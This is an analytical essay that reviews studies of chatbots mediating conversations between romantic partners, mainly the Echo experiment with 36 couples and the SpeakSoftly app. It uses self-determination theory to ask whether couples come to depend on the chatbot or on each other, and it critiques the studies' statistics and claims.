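# Chatbots That Mediate Disclosure Between Partners: Whether People Come to Depend on the Machine or on Each Other

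## What a mediating chatbot is and how self-determination theory describes motives

A mediating chatbot is a program that joins a conversation between two people and helps them talk to each other. It may ask them both a personal question, prompt one to respond to what the other has said, or restate one person's complaint in words the other finds easier to hear. Some researchers have built such programs for romantic couples, and a couple can also ask a general assistant such as ChatGPT to mediate. It is still unclear whether partners who talk this way come to rely more on each other or more on the program.

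One conversation from an experiment in *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (Jiang, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) shows both possibilities. Couples in the experiment joined a group chat with a chatbot named Echo, which asked both partners to name a dream they had always had but never tried, and to say what held them back. One partner wrote that she missed acting. She had given up her classes because people there commented so much on appearance, which was bad for her mental health. The other wanted a house in the mountains, but it would cost too much and be too far from loved ones. Echo acknowledged both answers, then asked each partner what the other's dream showed about what mattered to that person, and whether they could do or say something small to help. Her partner told her that the dream was within reach, that she should take "a small leap of faith", and that the remarks about looks were just noise.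 She, in turn, offered to work with her partner on the money for the house.

Then she asked Echo for advice for the two of them. Echo told them to keep talking about their dreams, take tiny steps and be gentle with each other. Her partner then asked a harder question, what to do if their dreams conflict, and got another long answer before turning back to her and promising support. So within a few minutes they had relied on each other at the program's suggestion and had also relied on the program. We can't tell from a single chat which of these would become a habit.

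Jiang and colleagues clearly hoped Echo would be a facilitator and not "a surrogate partner". It writes only when someone calls it, it phrases its questions as invitations, and by their account it repeatedly handed questions about the relationship back to the couple. They warned the underlying model against becoming the user's "main emotional responder", but they also told it to be "part coach, part best friend, part philosopher", which conflicts with that warning. In the conversation about dreams, Echo did give advice when the couple asked for it, though much of it amounted to "talk to each other".

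### Mediator, companion, private adviser

A mediating chatbot talks with both partners in one conversation, and both see what it writes. This design is still rare. *Design Framework for Conversational Agent in Couple relationships* (Jung and Park, 2025) reviewed twelve studies of chatbots for couples' relationships and sorted them with terms from couple therapy: individual (one partner takes part), concurrent (both use the same agent separately) and conjoint (both use it together). Seven of the twelve involved only one partner. Only two are listed as conjoint: a smart speaker that joined a couple's conversation, and PocketBot, a scripted chatbot for long-distance couples with a shared chat room and a private room for each partner.

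Researchers have also tested AI mediators outside romantic relationships. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) gave pairs of disputants an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. The AI reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human novices did. The evidence that it also helped disputants find deals that were better for both sides was only marginally significant. Experienced mediators might have done better than the novices, and a dispute between experimental participants is very different from one between spouses, but the result suggests that a program can calm two people down while they deal with each other.

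A companion chatbot, such as one on Replika or Character.AI, is itself the user's friend or romantic partner, with no second human in the conversation. Some users also have human partners. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of 1,506 posts in a Reddit community for people with AI companions, found that 4.1% described using the companion openly alongside a human partner, 0.7% described hiding it from one, and 1.1% described replacing human relationships with it. In 72.1%, the writer was single or didn't mention a partner. Because that category doesn't separate the two, the figures are weak evidence of how many companion users live in couples.

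In the remaining arrangement, one partner consults an assistant alone, usually to draft an apology or work out what an ambiguous text meant. Wang and Luppi (2026), in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, call this a "covert triad" when the other partner doesn't know that the chatbot is involved. They studied 131 public posts, videos and articles. In one, a wife discovered that her husband had used ChatGPT for every card he had given her and for months of apologies. Their search terms favored accounts of trouble (one was "boyfriend using AI to text me"), so the sample can't show how common any of this is. It also includes a couple who used ChatGPT as a mediator. Stuck in a recurring argument about chores, they switched on its voice mode together and asked it to translate each side to the other.

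These labels describe ways of using a chatbot more than kinds of chatbot, and people move between them. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, one participant talked to a character called Psychologist mainly about conflicts with a boyfriend, using the companion as a private adviser. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people sometimes form relationships with ordinary assistants unintentionally while using them for work. When a couple uses a chatbot, it is important to track who hears a disclosure and who answers it.

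### How disclosure produces closeness

Who responds to a disclosure matters because of how psychologists think intimacy develops. In a model that Reis and Shaver proposed in 1988, one person reveals something personal, the other responds, and the speaker then interprets the response. The speaker feels closer to the listener if the response seems to show understanding, validation and caring. *Intimacy as an Interpersonal Process* (Laurenceau, Barrett and Pietromonaco, 1998) defines understanding as accurately grasping the speaker's needs, feelings and situation, validation as confirming that the speaker is accepted and valued, and caring as showing affection and concern. In this model, the speaker's interpretation matters more than the disclosure or the response itself, so a sincere reply does little if the speaker doesn't feel understood, validated or cared for. When the exchange goes well,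 it encourages further disclosure and the partners swap roles. Over many conversations, the feeling of closeness develops into a general view of the relationship.

Diary studies fit the model reasonably well. In the 1998 work, students filled in a record after each social interaction of ten minutes or more. They reported more intimacy when they had disclosed more and when the other person had, and feeling that the other person was responsive accounted for part of that link. Disclosing emotions predicted intimacy better than disclosing facts. Laurenceau, Barrett and Rovine (2005), in *The Interpersonal Process Model of Intimacy in Marriage*, had both partners in 96 married couples complete separate diaries on 42 consecutive evenings, and found the same pattern. But each person rated disclosure, responsiveness and closeness on the same form, so a good mood could easily have raised all three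 ratings. The diaries show that the three vary together from day to day, but they are less informative about which causes which.

After the couple described their dreams to Echo, the chatbot replied first, writing that it completely understood missing the performing arts. In the model's terms, this was an attempt at understanding and validation, and it came before the speaker's partner had replied. If feeling understood is what produces closeness, it matters a good deal whether the speaker credits that feeling to her partner or to the chatbot.

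### Three needs and a range of motives

Self-determination theory (SDT), a theory of motivation developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, explains persistence and well-being by people's reasons for acting and by whether their surroundings satisfy three basic needs. *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective* (Ryan and Deci, 2020) defines autonomy as a sense of initiative and ownership in one's actions, competence as a feeling of mastery, and relatedness as a sense of belonging and connection. In SDT, a need is something whose frustration damages anyone's motivation and wellness, so a person can want a chatbot very much without needing it in this sense.

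Other people can support or frustrate these needs. *Self-Determination Theory as a Fundamental Theory of Close Relationships* (La Guardia and Patrick, 2008) applies this to couples. A partner supports autonomy by trying to see things from the other's perspective, competence by setting clear and reasonable expectations, and relatedness by showing care that doesn't depend on good behaviour. In the paper's example, a husband is trying to handle his feelings. His wife can help by listening and working out with him what he feels, but she undermines his competence if she takes over and solves the problem for him. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that writes a comforting message on someone's behalf would support that person's competence less than one that asks what they'd like to say.

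SDT also sorts people's reasons for doing things. In each row below, someone who is worried about losing their job tells their partner, but the reason differs.

| Motive | What drives the person | A reason for telling a partner about the worry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| External | Reward or punishment from others | "There'll be a row if I'm found to have hidden it." |
| Introjected | Guilt, shame, anxiety or self-esteem | "Good partners share things. I'd feel guilty keeping quiet." |
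| Identified | A value the person personally endorses | "It's important to us to know what the other is going through." |
| Integrated | A value that also fits the person's other values | "Being open is how I want to live, with my partner and with everyone else." |
| Intrinsic | Interest or enjoyment | "I like thinking things through together." |

External and introjected motives count as controlled, and the other three as autonomous. Amotivation is a separate category, in which the person sees no point in acting ("talking won't change anything"). People usually have a mixture of motives, so researchers often score the balance between autonomous and controlled motives instead of assigning one label. Few people will probably be intrinsically motivated to talk about losing a job. Identified motivation is a more realistic hope, since people can fully endorse a conversation they don't enjoy.

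The distinction matters because the same behaviour seems to go with different outcomes depending on the motive. In a study of dating couples that La Guardia and Patrick review, people who felt more pressure to care for their partner felt less vital, less intimate and less satisfied, and their partners felt less secure and less satisfied too. This looks like a correlation, and the cause could run the other way, since people in unhappy relationships may come to experience care as a burden. Still, it is a good reason not to judge a mediating chatbot by how many supportive messages it elicits. A partner might write one because it expresses what they feel, or because the bot asked and the other person is watching. Participants in the Echo study could skip any question, but partners in a group chat can see each other do so.

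### How a prompted habit becomes one's own

In SDT, internalisation is the process by which a behaviour that began under pressure or prompting becomes the person's own. A couple might at first talk about their worries so that nobody gets upset, and later do so because both partners value it. SDT researchers expect more internalised behaviour to last longer and to go with greater well-being.

Deci, Ryan and Williams (1996) list conditions that help the process: choice, a suitable level of challenge, informative feedback, personal involvement and acknowledgement of feelings. Ryan and Deci add giving a meaningful reason for a request. They also distinguish structure (clear expectations, consistent guidelines and useful feedback) from control (pressure to behave in a certain way). The difference can be subtle. In classroom research they review, students had more autonomous motivation when teachers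 offered hints to those who were stuck, and less when teachers told them the answers.

Echo followed this approach closely. It gave reasons (naming a dream is a first step towards it), acknowledged feelings, set out each task in steps, kept a warm tone and let the couple decide when to move on. But Ryan and Deci warn that a choice between options nobody wants doesn't support autonomy, and "next question or a joke?" may not be much of a choice. I'd also be cautious about applying the evidence they review to couples, because it comes mostly from schools, where one side teaches and the other learns, whereas partners are supposed to support each other.

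Another difficulty is that couples using a mediating chatbot practise both responding supportively to each other and opening the chat when they want a serious conversation. Choice, good reasons and warmth could help them internalise either behaviour. If a couple sincerely value their evenings with Echo, SDT counts that as internalisation and predicts that they will continue them.

### Two meanings of "human dependence"

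That is why "human dependence" needs to be split into separate meanings. It can mean a person's dependence on a system. Someone depends on a chatbot in this sense if they do worse or feel distress without it, or if they want it more and more without benefiting more from it. Young adults surveyed in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) linked dependence on chatbots with a decline in their own abilities. The amount someone uses a chatbot is by itself a poor guide to dependence. In interviews for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), people who found AI helpful in their relationships tended to use it less over time, partly because they had learned to communicate without it.

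The phrase can also mean people's dependence on one another, which includes what SDT researchers call emotional reliance, a willingness to turn to a particular person for support. With mediating chatbots, the question is how a change in one kind of dependence affects the other. One could grow as the other shrinks, if the program takes over part of what the partner used to do or if the partners come to rely on each other and need the program less. Both could also grow, if a couple opens up more than before but only when the chatbot is there. All of these outcomes are compatible with SDT's list of needs, because a chatbot may satisfy some needs directly. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) reports that users found relatedness, competence and autonomy in talking to the machine itself, though it also constrained their autonomy.

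Autonomy in SDT means willingness, not independence, so the theory does not treat all dependence as failure. *Relationships*, a page on the theory's website, states that a person may freely choose to depend on a partner. Technology designers often equate autonomy with doing things alone. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026), a study of assistive technology, criticises this habit and finds that designs which pushed people towards self-reliance regardless of their wishes often thwarted their need for connection. In SDT's terms, someone who gladly asks their partner for comfort is acting autonomously, while someone who copes alone because they would feel ashamed to ask is not.

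## The experiment with 36 couples

Jiang and colleagues designed Echo around SDT and tested it in a randomised experiment, which they presented in 2026 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. They wanted to know whether the chatbot could get partners to support each other's needs instead of just supporting those needs itself. Some couples therefore got a version that was warm and encouraging but never asked them to support each other. In principle, comparing this version with the full one distinguishes the chatbot's support from the partner's.

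Jiang and colleagues recruited 36 couples (72 people) through campus channels. Most participants were young (24.9 years old on average) and dating. Only six people were married, and the median relationship had lasted two years. Each couple took part in one session. They filled in a questionnaire and then joined a group chat on the messaging app Telegram with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The partners sat in separate places so that they couldn't talk outside the chat, and the experimenter left before the conversation began. Afterwards, the partners filled in a second questionnaire and gave a short interview.

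### Three versions of the chatbot

Every couple got the same three questions, adapted from the "36 Questions", a list of increasingly personal questions that psychologists use to create closeness. Each question was meant to address one SDT need. People described a day they remembered as close to perfect (autonomy, because it shows what someone would freely choose), then a dream they hadn't tried to pursue (competence), and then something meaningful about themselves that others often miss (relatedness).

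Jiang and colleagues randomly assigned 12 couples to each of three arms:

- **Questions only.** The chatbot delivered the three questions and did little else.
- **Bot support.** Echo chatted with the couple first and gave them its usual reasons, choices and warm replies.
- **Full support.** Echo did all of this and also followed each question with a "reflection" phase, in which it asked each partner to respond supportively to what the other had written.

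In the reflection on the perfect day, for instance, Echo asked each person whether there was "something you could do to help them live that vibe more often".

Excerpts from the chats show the difference this could make. In one couple in the bot-support arm, one partner wanted a home of their own and the other wanted to overcome self-doubt. Echo praised them both and told them they could react to each other's answers or keep chatting with it. One wrote "Im up for anything" and the other wrote "Me too". In the full arm, a woman wanted to write a book and her partner wanted financial freedom. When Echo asked what each dream showed about the other person, he wrote that her love of fiction made her more endearing to him, and that he could offer support without judging what she wrote. Jiang and colleagues picked these excerpts to illustrate the contrast, so we can't tell from them how often it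 occurred.

### How the study scored motives

Jiang and colleagues measured why people disclose things to their partner with a shortened version of a scale from *The unique contributions of motivations to maintain a relationship* (Gaine and La Guardia, 2009). They cut the original 26 possible reasons for sharing feelings or thoughts to 12. People rate how true each reason is for them, from 1 to 7. Six of the reasons are autonomous ("Because I value being open in my relationship") and six are controlled ("Because my partner keeps asking questions until I share"), and each set is averaged into a separate score. The scale leaves out integrated motivation because Gaine and La Guardia doubted that people could judge how one activity fits with the rest of their values.

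A single scale from pressured to willing fitted Gaine and La Guardia's data very poorly. Gaine (2011), in *The Implications of Relational Activity Motivations for Relationship Well-Being*, later found almost no correlation between willingness and pressure scores among 185 married people, so someone can come to feel less pressure to talk without becoming more willing to. Marital well-being was higher among people who felt more willing and lower among those who felt more pressured, though these are only correlations.

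Gaine's married participants averaged 5.74 on autonomous motivation and 3.19 on controlled motivation, across activities that included sex, practical help and gifts as well as disclosure. The couples who talked to Echo started at about the same levels, 5.91 and just over 3. They didn't feel coerced into opening up, so Echo had limited room to make them more willing.

The questionnaires also covered vitality (feeling alive and energetic), self-esteem, mood and closeness. People rated closeness by choosing one of seven pictures of two circles, where more overlap meant feeling closer to their partner. Two coders then read the chats and scored how deep each person's disclosures were, from 1 to 3, and how well each person supported their partner's autonomy, competence and relatedness, from 0 to 3.

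### What changed

Disclosure was deeper in both supported arms than with questions only. For personal information, the average depth was 1.37 with questions only, 1.97 with bot support and 2.28 with full support. The order was the same for thoughts and for feelings. The two supported arms didn't differ significantly on any of the three measures, so prompts to support one's partner don't seem necessary for deeper disclosure.

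It is less clear that warmth and choice were responsible. Echo was also instructed to encourage answers of more than a few sentences, with details such as who was there and what the mood was like, and the coders counted this kind of elaboration as depth. Some of the difference probably came from Echo prompting people to write more.

The table gives the average scores before and after the session. Jiang and colleagues adjusted the motivation scores for things like age and relationship length.

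| Measure | Questions only | Bot support | Full support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closeness (1–7) | 5.00 → 5.42 | 5.38 → 5.96 | 5.17 → 6.00 |
| Controlled motivation (1–7) | 3.09 → 2.74 | 3.23 → 2.17 | 3.08 → 2.44 |
| Autonomous motivation (1–7) | 5.99 → 5.88 | 5.96 → 6.07 | 6.02 → 6.18 |
| Vitality (6–42) | 30.2 → 30.6 | 29.8 → 33.2 | 28.2 → 31.5 |

Jiang and colleagues report that closeness rose only in the full arm. The change in closeness differed between the arms (p = .020), with an effect size (partial eta squared) of .11. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation that an effect accounts for once the other effects in the analysis are set aside. The authors calculated that the study could reliably detect effects of .12 or more, and they advise caution about the closeness result because it falls just under that threshold. When a small study detects an effect of this size,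 it also tends to overestimate it.

Controlled motivation fell in all three arms, with a much larger effect size of .35. The fall didn't differ significantly between arms (p = .073). Autonomous motivation didn't change significantly. This could be a ceiling effect, because more than half of the participants started at 6 or above. Jiang and colleagues point out that autonomous motivation usually takes months to rise in health programmes.

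### Partner support appeared where Echo asked for it

In their abstract, Jiang and colleagues claim that only the full version "reliably elicited partner-provided need support". The question phases are the fairest test of this claim because all three arms included them. In those phases, support for relatedness averaged 0.51 with questions only, 1.24 with bot support and 1.50 with full support. Both supported arms did better than questions only, but they didn't differ significantly from each other. Support for autonomy and competence didn't differ significantly between any of the arms. So couples showed each other more warmth when Echo gave them support, whether or not it also asked them to be supportive. In a differently worded abstract on co-author Dorien Herremans's website, Jiang and colleagues say that both supported versions elicited more relatedness support than the questions alone,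 which fits these numbers better.

The additional support in the full arm came in the reflection phases, where partners were far more supportive on all three needs than in the question phases. But only the full arm had reflection phases, and in them Echo explicitly asked people to be supportive. The experiment therefore shows that partners support each other more when a chatbot asks them to.

Prompted support could still be valuable. In a pilot with six couples, partners often missed chances to support each other when nothing prompted them. One man in the full arm said in his interview that he often felt supportive, but "it never occurred to me to say that". If a prompt gets him to say it, his partner benefits, but that is weak evidence that he has learned to do it without one.

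The order of the phases allows a rough check of whether practice in supporting each other carried over. Couples in the full arm had already practised responding to each other before they reached the second and third questions. If the practice had carried over, they should have been more supportive in those question phases than couples in the bot-support arm, who had no practice. Averaged over all three questions, full-arm couples scored slightly higher on every kind of support (0.67 against 0.36 for competence, for example), but none of these differences was significant. With 24 people per arm, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Couples may also have held back support because they had learned that Echo would ask for it next.

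### How much closer the couples became

After the session, average closeness was 6.00 in the full arm and 5.96 in the bot-support arm. The full arm gained more (0.83 points against 0.58) mainly because it had started lower. The questions-only arm gained 0.42. Jiang and colleagues report no direct test of whether the full arm gained more than the bot-support arm. They conclude that closeness rose only with full support because the before-and-after difference was significant in that arm (p = .025) and not in the other two (p = .208 and .243), but this doesn't show that the arms changed by different amounts.

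The p-values for the separate arms are also suspect. Jiang and colleagues analysed closeness and vitality with the aligned rank transform, a method for data that don't follow a bell curve. To test whether change differs between arms, the method subtracts the other effects, including the average change over time, and ranks what remains. Elkin, Higgins and colleagues (2021), in *An Aligned Rank Transform Procedure for Multifactor Contrast Tests*, ran simulations on 72,000 artificial data sets and found that follow-up comparisons on such ranks are often wrong and can both show differences that don't exist and miss ones that do. They published a corrected procedure but hadn't validated it for designs like this one, which compare people both with each other and with their earlier selves.

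Jiang and colleagues don't mention using the correction, and their vitality results suggest that they didn't use it. Vitality rose by 0.4 points with questions only, which they list as significant (p = .028), and by 3.4 points with bot support, which they list as non-significant (p = .135). In the text they describe the opposite pattern, with vitality improving in the supported arms and stagnating with questions only. The listed p-values would make sense if the average rise had already been subtracted, since the questions-only arm would then appear to have got worse. In the abstract on Herremans's website, they do write that vitality "declined" in that arm, although its average rose slightly.

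If the same thing happened with closeness, the p-value of .208 is no reason to think that closeness stayed the same with bot support. The averages more naturally suggest that closeness rose somewhat in every arm, and perhaps most in the full one.

Another problem is *nonindependence*, which means that the scores of two people in a couple are more alike than those of two people from different couples. Ignoring it can bias significance tests, according to *Stress and Mental Health in Families With Different Income Levels*. *Comparing the effects of a mindfulness versus relaxation intervention*, a trial with couples, accounted for it by modelling both partners' answers together. Jiang and colleagues allowed for the fact that each person answered twice, but they don't describe any adjustment for which people belonged to the same couple. They also list the length of the chat for 24 people per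 arm, although each arm had only 12 chats.

How much this matters depends on how strongly the partners' changes were correlated, which Jiang and colleagues don't report. The overall fall in controlled motivation is large enough that it would very likely remain statistically significant even if the correlation were taken into account. The closeness result is less secure, because a rough calculation suggests that a correlation of about .3 would be enough to raise its p-value above .05.

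Even if the full-support couples did gain more closeness, the prompts to support one's partner may not be the reason, because these couples also spent longer together. The median session lasted 103.5 minutes with full support, 60 with bot support and 35 with questions only. The median chat took 79.5, 32.5 and 12.5 minutes, respectively. An extra three quarters of an hour of personal conversation might bring a couple closer whatever the chatbot asks. In the last reflection phase, Echo also asked people whether anything their partner had shared made them feel closer, and soon afterwards they rated how close they felt. Some may have given a higher rating because the question suggested it, or because they could tell what the researchers hoped to find.

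### Why controlled motivation fell

Jiang and colleagues conclude that Echo's supportive style relieves the pressure people can feel in structured conversations about intimacy. But controlled motivation also fell when the chatbot only asked questions and offered no reasons, warmth or feedback. It fell most in the bot-support arm, by 1.06 points, compared with 0.64 in the full arm. Since p = .073 in such a small study, a real difference between the arms is quite possible. If there is one, the results favour the version in which the chatbot gave support itself and never prompted the partners to support each other.

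The experiment had no comparison group of couples who talked without a chatbot, and none who only filled in the questionnaire twice. So the fall could come from discussing three pleasant questions, or from seeing the same items again an hour later.

It's also unclear whether people were answering the same question both times. In the appendix, the question is "Why do you usually share your thoughts and feelings in your relationship?" In the main text, the example item begins "I shared because", which seems to refer to the conversation that had just ended. If the second questionnaire used that wording, the study compared people's usual reasons for opening up with their reasons for opening up to their partner in front of Echo. One item is about a partner who keeps asking questions until you share. Echo asked the questions during the session, so people could honestly rate this item lower afterwards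 even if nothing had changed between them and their partner.

If both questionnaires asked about people's usual reasons, it is hard to see how an hour or so of chatting could have changed those reasons for a couple who had been together for two years. But they might have remembered their habits more kindly after a pleasant conversation.

The closeness item has a similar problem. The only wording in the appendix refers to how connected people felt "during the conversation", and no conversation had taken place before the session.

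On either reading, the fall in controlled motivation isn't good evidence that anyone internalised the habit of supportive talk. Jiang and colleagues note that, according to SDT, pressured reasons often weaken before people find reasons of their own, which may have been starting to happen here. But Gaine's results suggest that the two kinds of motivation are largely separate, so a fall in one doesn't imply that the other will rise.

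### What the study can tell us about reliance on Echo

The experiment did not measure dependence on the chatbot. Jiang and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they would miss Echo, or whether they would rather take a worry to it or to their partner, but they did ask how well the chatbot had supported each of the three needs. Relatedness, which included feeling close to the chatbot or emotionally supported by it, averaged 3.52 out of 7 with questions only, 5.92 with bot support and 5.44 with full support. This was the clearest difference between the arms on any of the questionnaires. The scores suggest that Echo itself was meeting some of the need for connection, even in the version that was supposed to have the partner do so, though feeling supported by a chatbot for an hour isn't the same as depending on it.

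There is less evidence about the partner. People's ratings of how well their needs were met in the relationship started high and didn't change significantly. In Reis and Shaver's model, feeling understood by a partner is the step that produces closeness, but Jiang and colleagues didn't ask people how well their partner had understood them during the session. So we can't tell from the study whether people attributed feeling understood to their partner or to Echo.

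The chats contain another sign that people treated Echo as more than a go-between. Jiang and colleagues built it to redirect requests for relationship advice to the partners, but they report that many couples asked it for advice directly. They don't say how many. The couple with the dreams of acting and a mountain house did so, as did a couple in the bot-support arm. The woman in that second couple asked Echo what it would suggest for the two of them, while her boyfriend wrote to her that he appreciated her every day.

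Echo had partly invited her request for suggestions by asking the couple, just before, whether there was anything else they wanted to chat about or tell it. The instructions that Jiang and colleagues published for the full version contain no explicit rule for handling requests for advice. A stricter chatbot might have received fewer such requests, or at least answered fewer. Asking a new and talkative chatbot for advice once, in an experiment, is also quite different from turning to it every time something goes wrong.

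Jiang and colleagues didn't observe the couples talking without Echo before the session or at any time after it, so they couldn't find out what the couples had learned. They hope that couples will eventually absorb the supportive habits and no longer need the chatbot, but they acknowledge that a single session can't show lasting change.

They also kept the conversations to happy memories and everyday hopes, avoiding conflict and trauma so as not to distress anyone. This was a sensible precaution, but it limited the experiment to conversations in which partners probably need the least help. In the interviews, some participants imagined other uses. One thought an impartial bot could serve as a "sanity check" when an argument threatened to escalate, and others compared Echo to a therapist who is free and always available. A couple who used it that way would be relying on it when they were upset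 with each other, which the experiment did not test.

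## The view that partners learn to do without the chatbot

Jiang and colleagues want couples to stop using Echo eventually. They compare it to therapy and write that "the ultimate goal of such scaffolding is its own obsolescence". Scaffolding means the help a teacher gives a learner who can't yet manage alone. They expect Echo to prompt partners to support each other until they do so without thinking and no longer need it. On this view, relying on the program in the first few weeks is a harmless part of learning.

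The view is plausible partly because many couples seem to lack occasions and words more than affection. Research that Jiang and colleagues cite finds that couples talk mostly about logistics, media and housework day to day. One participant told Echo that she and her partner were "quite bad at expressing ourselves", and later said in the interview that it "taught me how to start". A few good examples might fix this problem. Echo's replies show what a supportive answer sounds like, and its questions prompt the partner to try giving one.

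After that, the partner's reaction can replace the program as the motivation. Someone who says something kind and sees their partner open up has a reason to do it again, and will have plenty of chances to do so without the chatbot. In terms of self-determination theory (SDT), they could then internalise the habit.

The argument has five steps, and so far there is evidence for only some of them.

| Step | What should happen | Observed or predicted? |
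| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower the pressure | Warmth, choice and good reasons make it easier to open up | Partly observed: pressured reasons for disclosure fell, but they also fell when the chatbot only asked questions |
| Prompt support | The chatbot asks each partner to respond to what the other has said | Observed: Echo's designers built this in |
| Partner responds | The partner says something supportive | Observed, mainly while Echo was asking for it |
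| Internalise the practice | Both partners come to value talking this way | Predicted: willing reasons for disclosure didn't change |
| Withdraw the help | The couple carry on alone | Predicted: Echo's designers never tried it |

For the last two steps, the Echo study reports only what people intended to do. Many participants said they meant to use the chatbot's ways of starting a deep conversation when they talked without it, and one expected to ask better questions "even without a chatbot". That is encouraging, but people often make similar plans after a good workshop and may not follow through.

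### Design choices meant to prevent dependence

Several of Echo's features come from earlier systems. In *pocketBot Is like a Knock-On-the-Door!*, Zheng, Markazi and colleagues (2021) tested PocketBot with nine long-distance couples for a week. The chatbot offered jokes, questions for "deep talk" and a "knock on the door" that signaled when to resume talking after a couple had avoided a conflict. Even partners who had been together for years made surprising discoveries through the deep-talk questions.

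*Remini* (Jiang, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) used a language model instead of a script. In the study, 24 pairs (14 pairs of friends, nine couples and one pair of siblings) recalled a happy shared memory with a chatbot's guidance. Half of the pairs used a simpler chatbot that asked for a memory but gave little help in exploring it. People who used Remini rated their partner as more responsive, with a median of 26 out of 28 against 24, but their sessions also lasted about twice as long. The result is still useful because the Echo study did not measure perceived responsiveness. Closeness rose in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

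In the same paper, Jiang and colleagues argue that a chatbot in a group chat carries less risk of over-dependence than a one-to-one companion, because its job is to get two people talking. That seems reasonable, but they didn't measure attachment to the chatbot. The designers of these systems also made more specific choices to keep the program in the background:

- The chatbot speaks only when someone calls it. Earlier research had found that chatbots can be intrusive in group chats, so Remini's designers wanted one that people could ignore while they talked to each other. Echo works the same way.
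- It gives no verdicts. Echo's designers wanted it to stay impartial and not tell couples what to decide. Chan, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *SpeakSoftly*, which describes an app for couples' arguments, warn that partners may compete over who is right if they see a chatbot as a referee.
- It sends questions about the relationship back to the partners. They then get the practice in answering, and the support comes from someone who will still be there tomorrow.
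- It leaves the wording to them. People who write their own message have to think about what they mean, and the partner who receives it can be more confident that the effort was real.

All four choices limit what the chatbot does during a conversation, but not how often a couple starts one. The first may strengthen the habit of turning to the chatbot, because Echo moves on only when someone calls it.

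The first choice may also be hard to keep in a commercial product. Some people in the Remini study wanted the chatbot to be more forward, and one said it should "sometimes interject". Jiang and colleagues were wary of this, since people might feel monitored. But in the Echo paper they recommend building this kind of help into the messaging apps that couples already use. Couples could then practise whenever they wanted, but it would be much harder for them to stop using the help.

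People also talk differently in front of a chatbot. One participant in the Remini study said that when alone with their partner, "I only have to mention keywords", whereas they had to tell the chatbot the whole story. Another left out the troubles of a trip because they didn't want to share them with a third party. One found the conversation more formal than usual. Couples who practise with a chatbot are learning to have tidier and more cheerful conversations than they have at home, and it isn't clear how much of the skill will transfer.

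### SpeakSoftly, an app that intercepts angry messages

SpeakSoftly deals with arguments, which Echo's designers avoided. It uses the psychologist Marshall Rosenberg's method of nonviolent communication, in which people say what they observed, what they feel, what they need and what they would like the other person to do, without blaming anyone.

In SpeakSoftly, partners write to each other in a web chat. When one presses send, a language model checks the message for personal judgments, labels, commands and accusations. If it finds any, the app holds the message back and shows the sender a pop-up. The sender can rewrite the message, or skip the pop-up and send the original. A separate button gives a private analysis of what both partners seem to feel and need, based on their last 20 messages. The other partner sees neither the pop-up nor the analysis, which puts SpeakSoftly somewhere between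 a mediating chatbot and a private adviser.

Chan and colleagues compared three modes:

- Basic Reminder says only that it has detected verbal aggression.
- Neutral Guide explains the problem and suggests a revision in a matter-of-fact tone. It also includes the analysis of feelings and needs.
- Empathetic Guide offers the same help in the voice of a friend. When someone successfully revises a message, it rewards them with a thumbs-up emoji and points on a private scoreboard.

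The statistics come from 31 people, mostly in their early twenties, from couples who often had hostile arguments by text. Each person discussed four real disagreements of moderate intensity with their partner, one without help and one in each mode. Each discussion lasted up to 16 minutes and was followed by a questionnaire, with a day's break between discussions. The table shows the median ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

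| What people rated | No help | Basic Reminder | Neutral Guide | Empathetic Guide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How they communicated | 5.00 | 5.29 | 5.71 | 5.71 |
| Reflection and empathy | 5.17 | 5.50 | 5.83 | 6.00 |
| Change in the relationship | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.67 | 5.67 |

Empathetic Guide significantly beat no help on all three measures. Neutral Guide significantly beat it on communication (p = .012) and, narrowly, on the relationship (p = .047). Basic Reminder didn't significantly beat it on any measure. So a pause alone seems to achieve little, and people need some idea of what to write instead.

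These are modest gains on self-ratings that were already fairly high. Chan and colleagues conclude that the app reduced verbal aggression, but they measured this by asking people rather than counting hostile messages. It is also unclear whether the discussion without help always came first. If it did, some of the improvement may just reflect people getting used to arguing in a study.

Chan and colleagues also claim that an empathetic tone is necessary for people to change how they think. Drawing on SDT, they argue that warmth makes people feel connected, which makes them more likely to internalise advice. If true, this would strengthen the case for obsolescence, but the experiment provides little evidence for it. The two guides didn't differ significantly from each other on any measure. Empathetic Guide added rewards as well as warmth, and the published instructions for Neutral Guide also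 specify an "empathetic tone". Even if warmth does help, in this app it came from the software, so people may have felt connected to the software.

Seven couples then completed a four-week phase in which they used the app for real conflicts, once in each mode. The group was too small for useful statistics, so Chan and colleagues report only what people said in interviews. Some now preferred Neutral Guide, because they had no patience for long messages when they were angry. Couples were free to argue outside the app, and three participants said that people are unlikely to move to a separate app mid-argument.

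### What people said they had learned

Chan and colleagues deliberately gave SpeakSoftly no button that replaces an angry message with the suggested one, because they think people learn by rewriting the message themselves. The interviews fit this idea. One participant picked out useful phrases without copying them word for word. Another had been surprised to hear that some of her usual phrases could hurt her partner, and said she avoided them in later conflicts.

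Seven participants described communicating more carefully in daily life. One had become more careful about word choice and had realised that "some things just shouldn't be said". Another was interested enough to look up nonviolent communication independently. Among the studies of Echo, Remini and SpeakSoftly, these are the best signs that people learn something from the program.

But these signs are weak, because people who volunteer to improve how they argue may be quick to notice improvement, and Chan and colleagues didn't check the reports against messages sent outside the app. The interviews also took place at the end of each phase of the study, so they can't show what people did after months without the chatbot.

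One of the most enthusiastic comments counts against this view. A participant said that advice from social media worked for a couple of days before old habits returned, whereas the AI "keeps reminding me and giving me concrete suggestions whenever I slip". The app may be a very good service, but the comment describes continued reliance on it.

The theory of habits that Chan and colleagues use has a similar problem. In their account, the pop-up is the trigger, rewriting is the routine, and the reward is a thumbs-up and a better conversation. A couple who stops using the app can still be rewarded with a better conversation, but they lose the trigger. For the habit to survive, they would need to notice their own anger and treat it as the new trigger.

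### Do thumbs-ups undermine the lesson?

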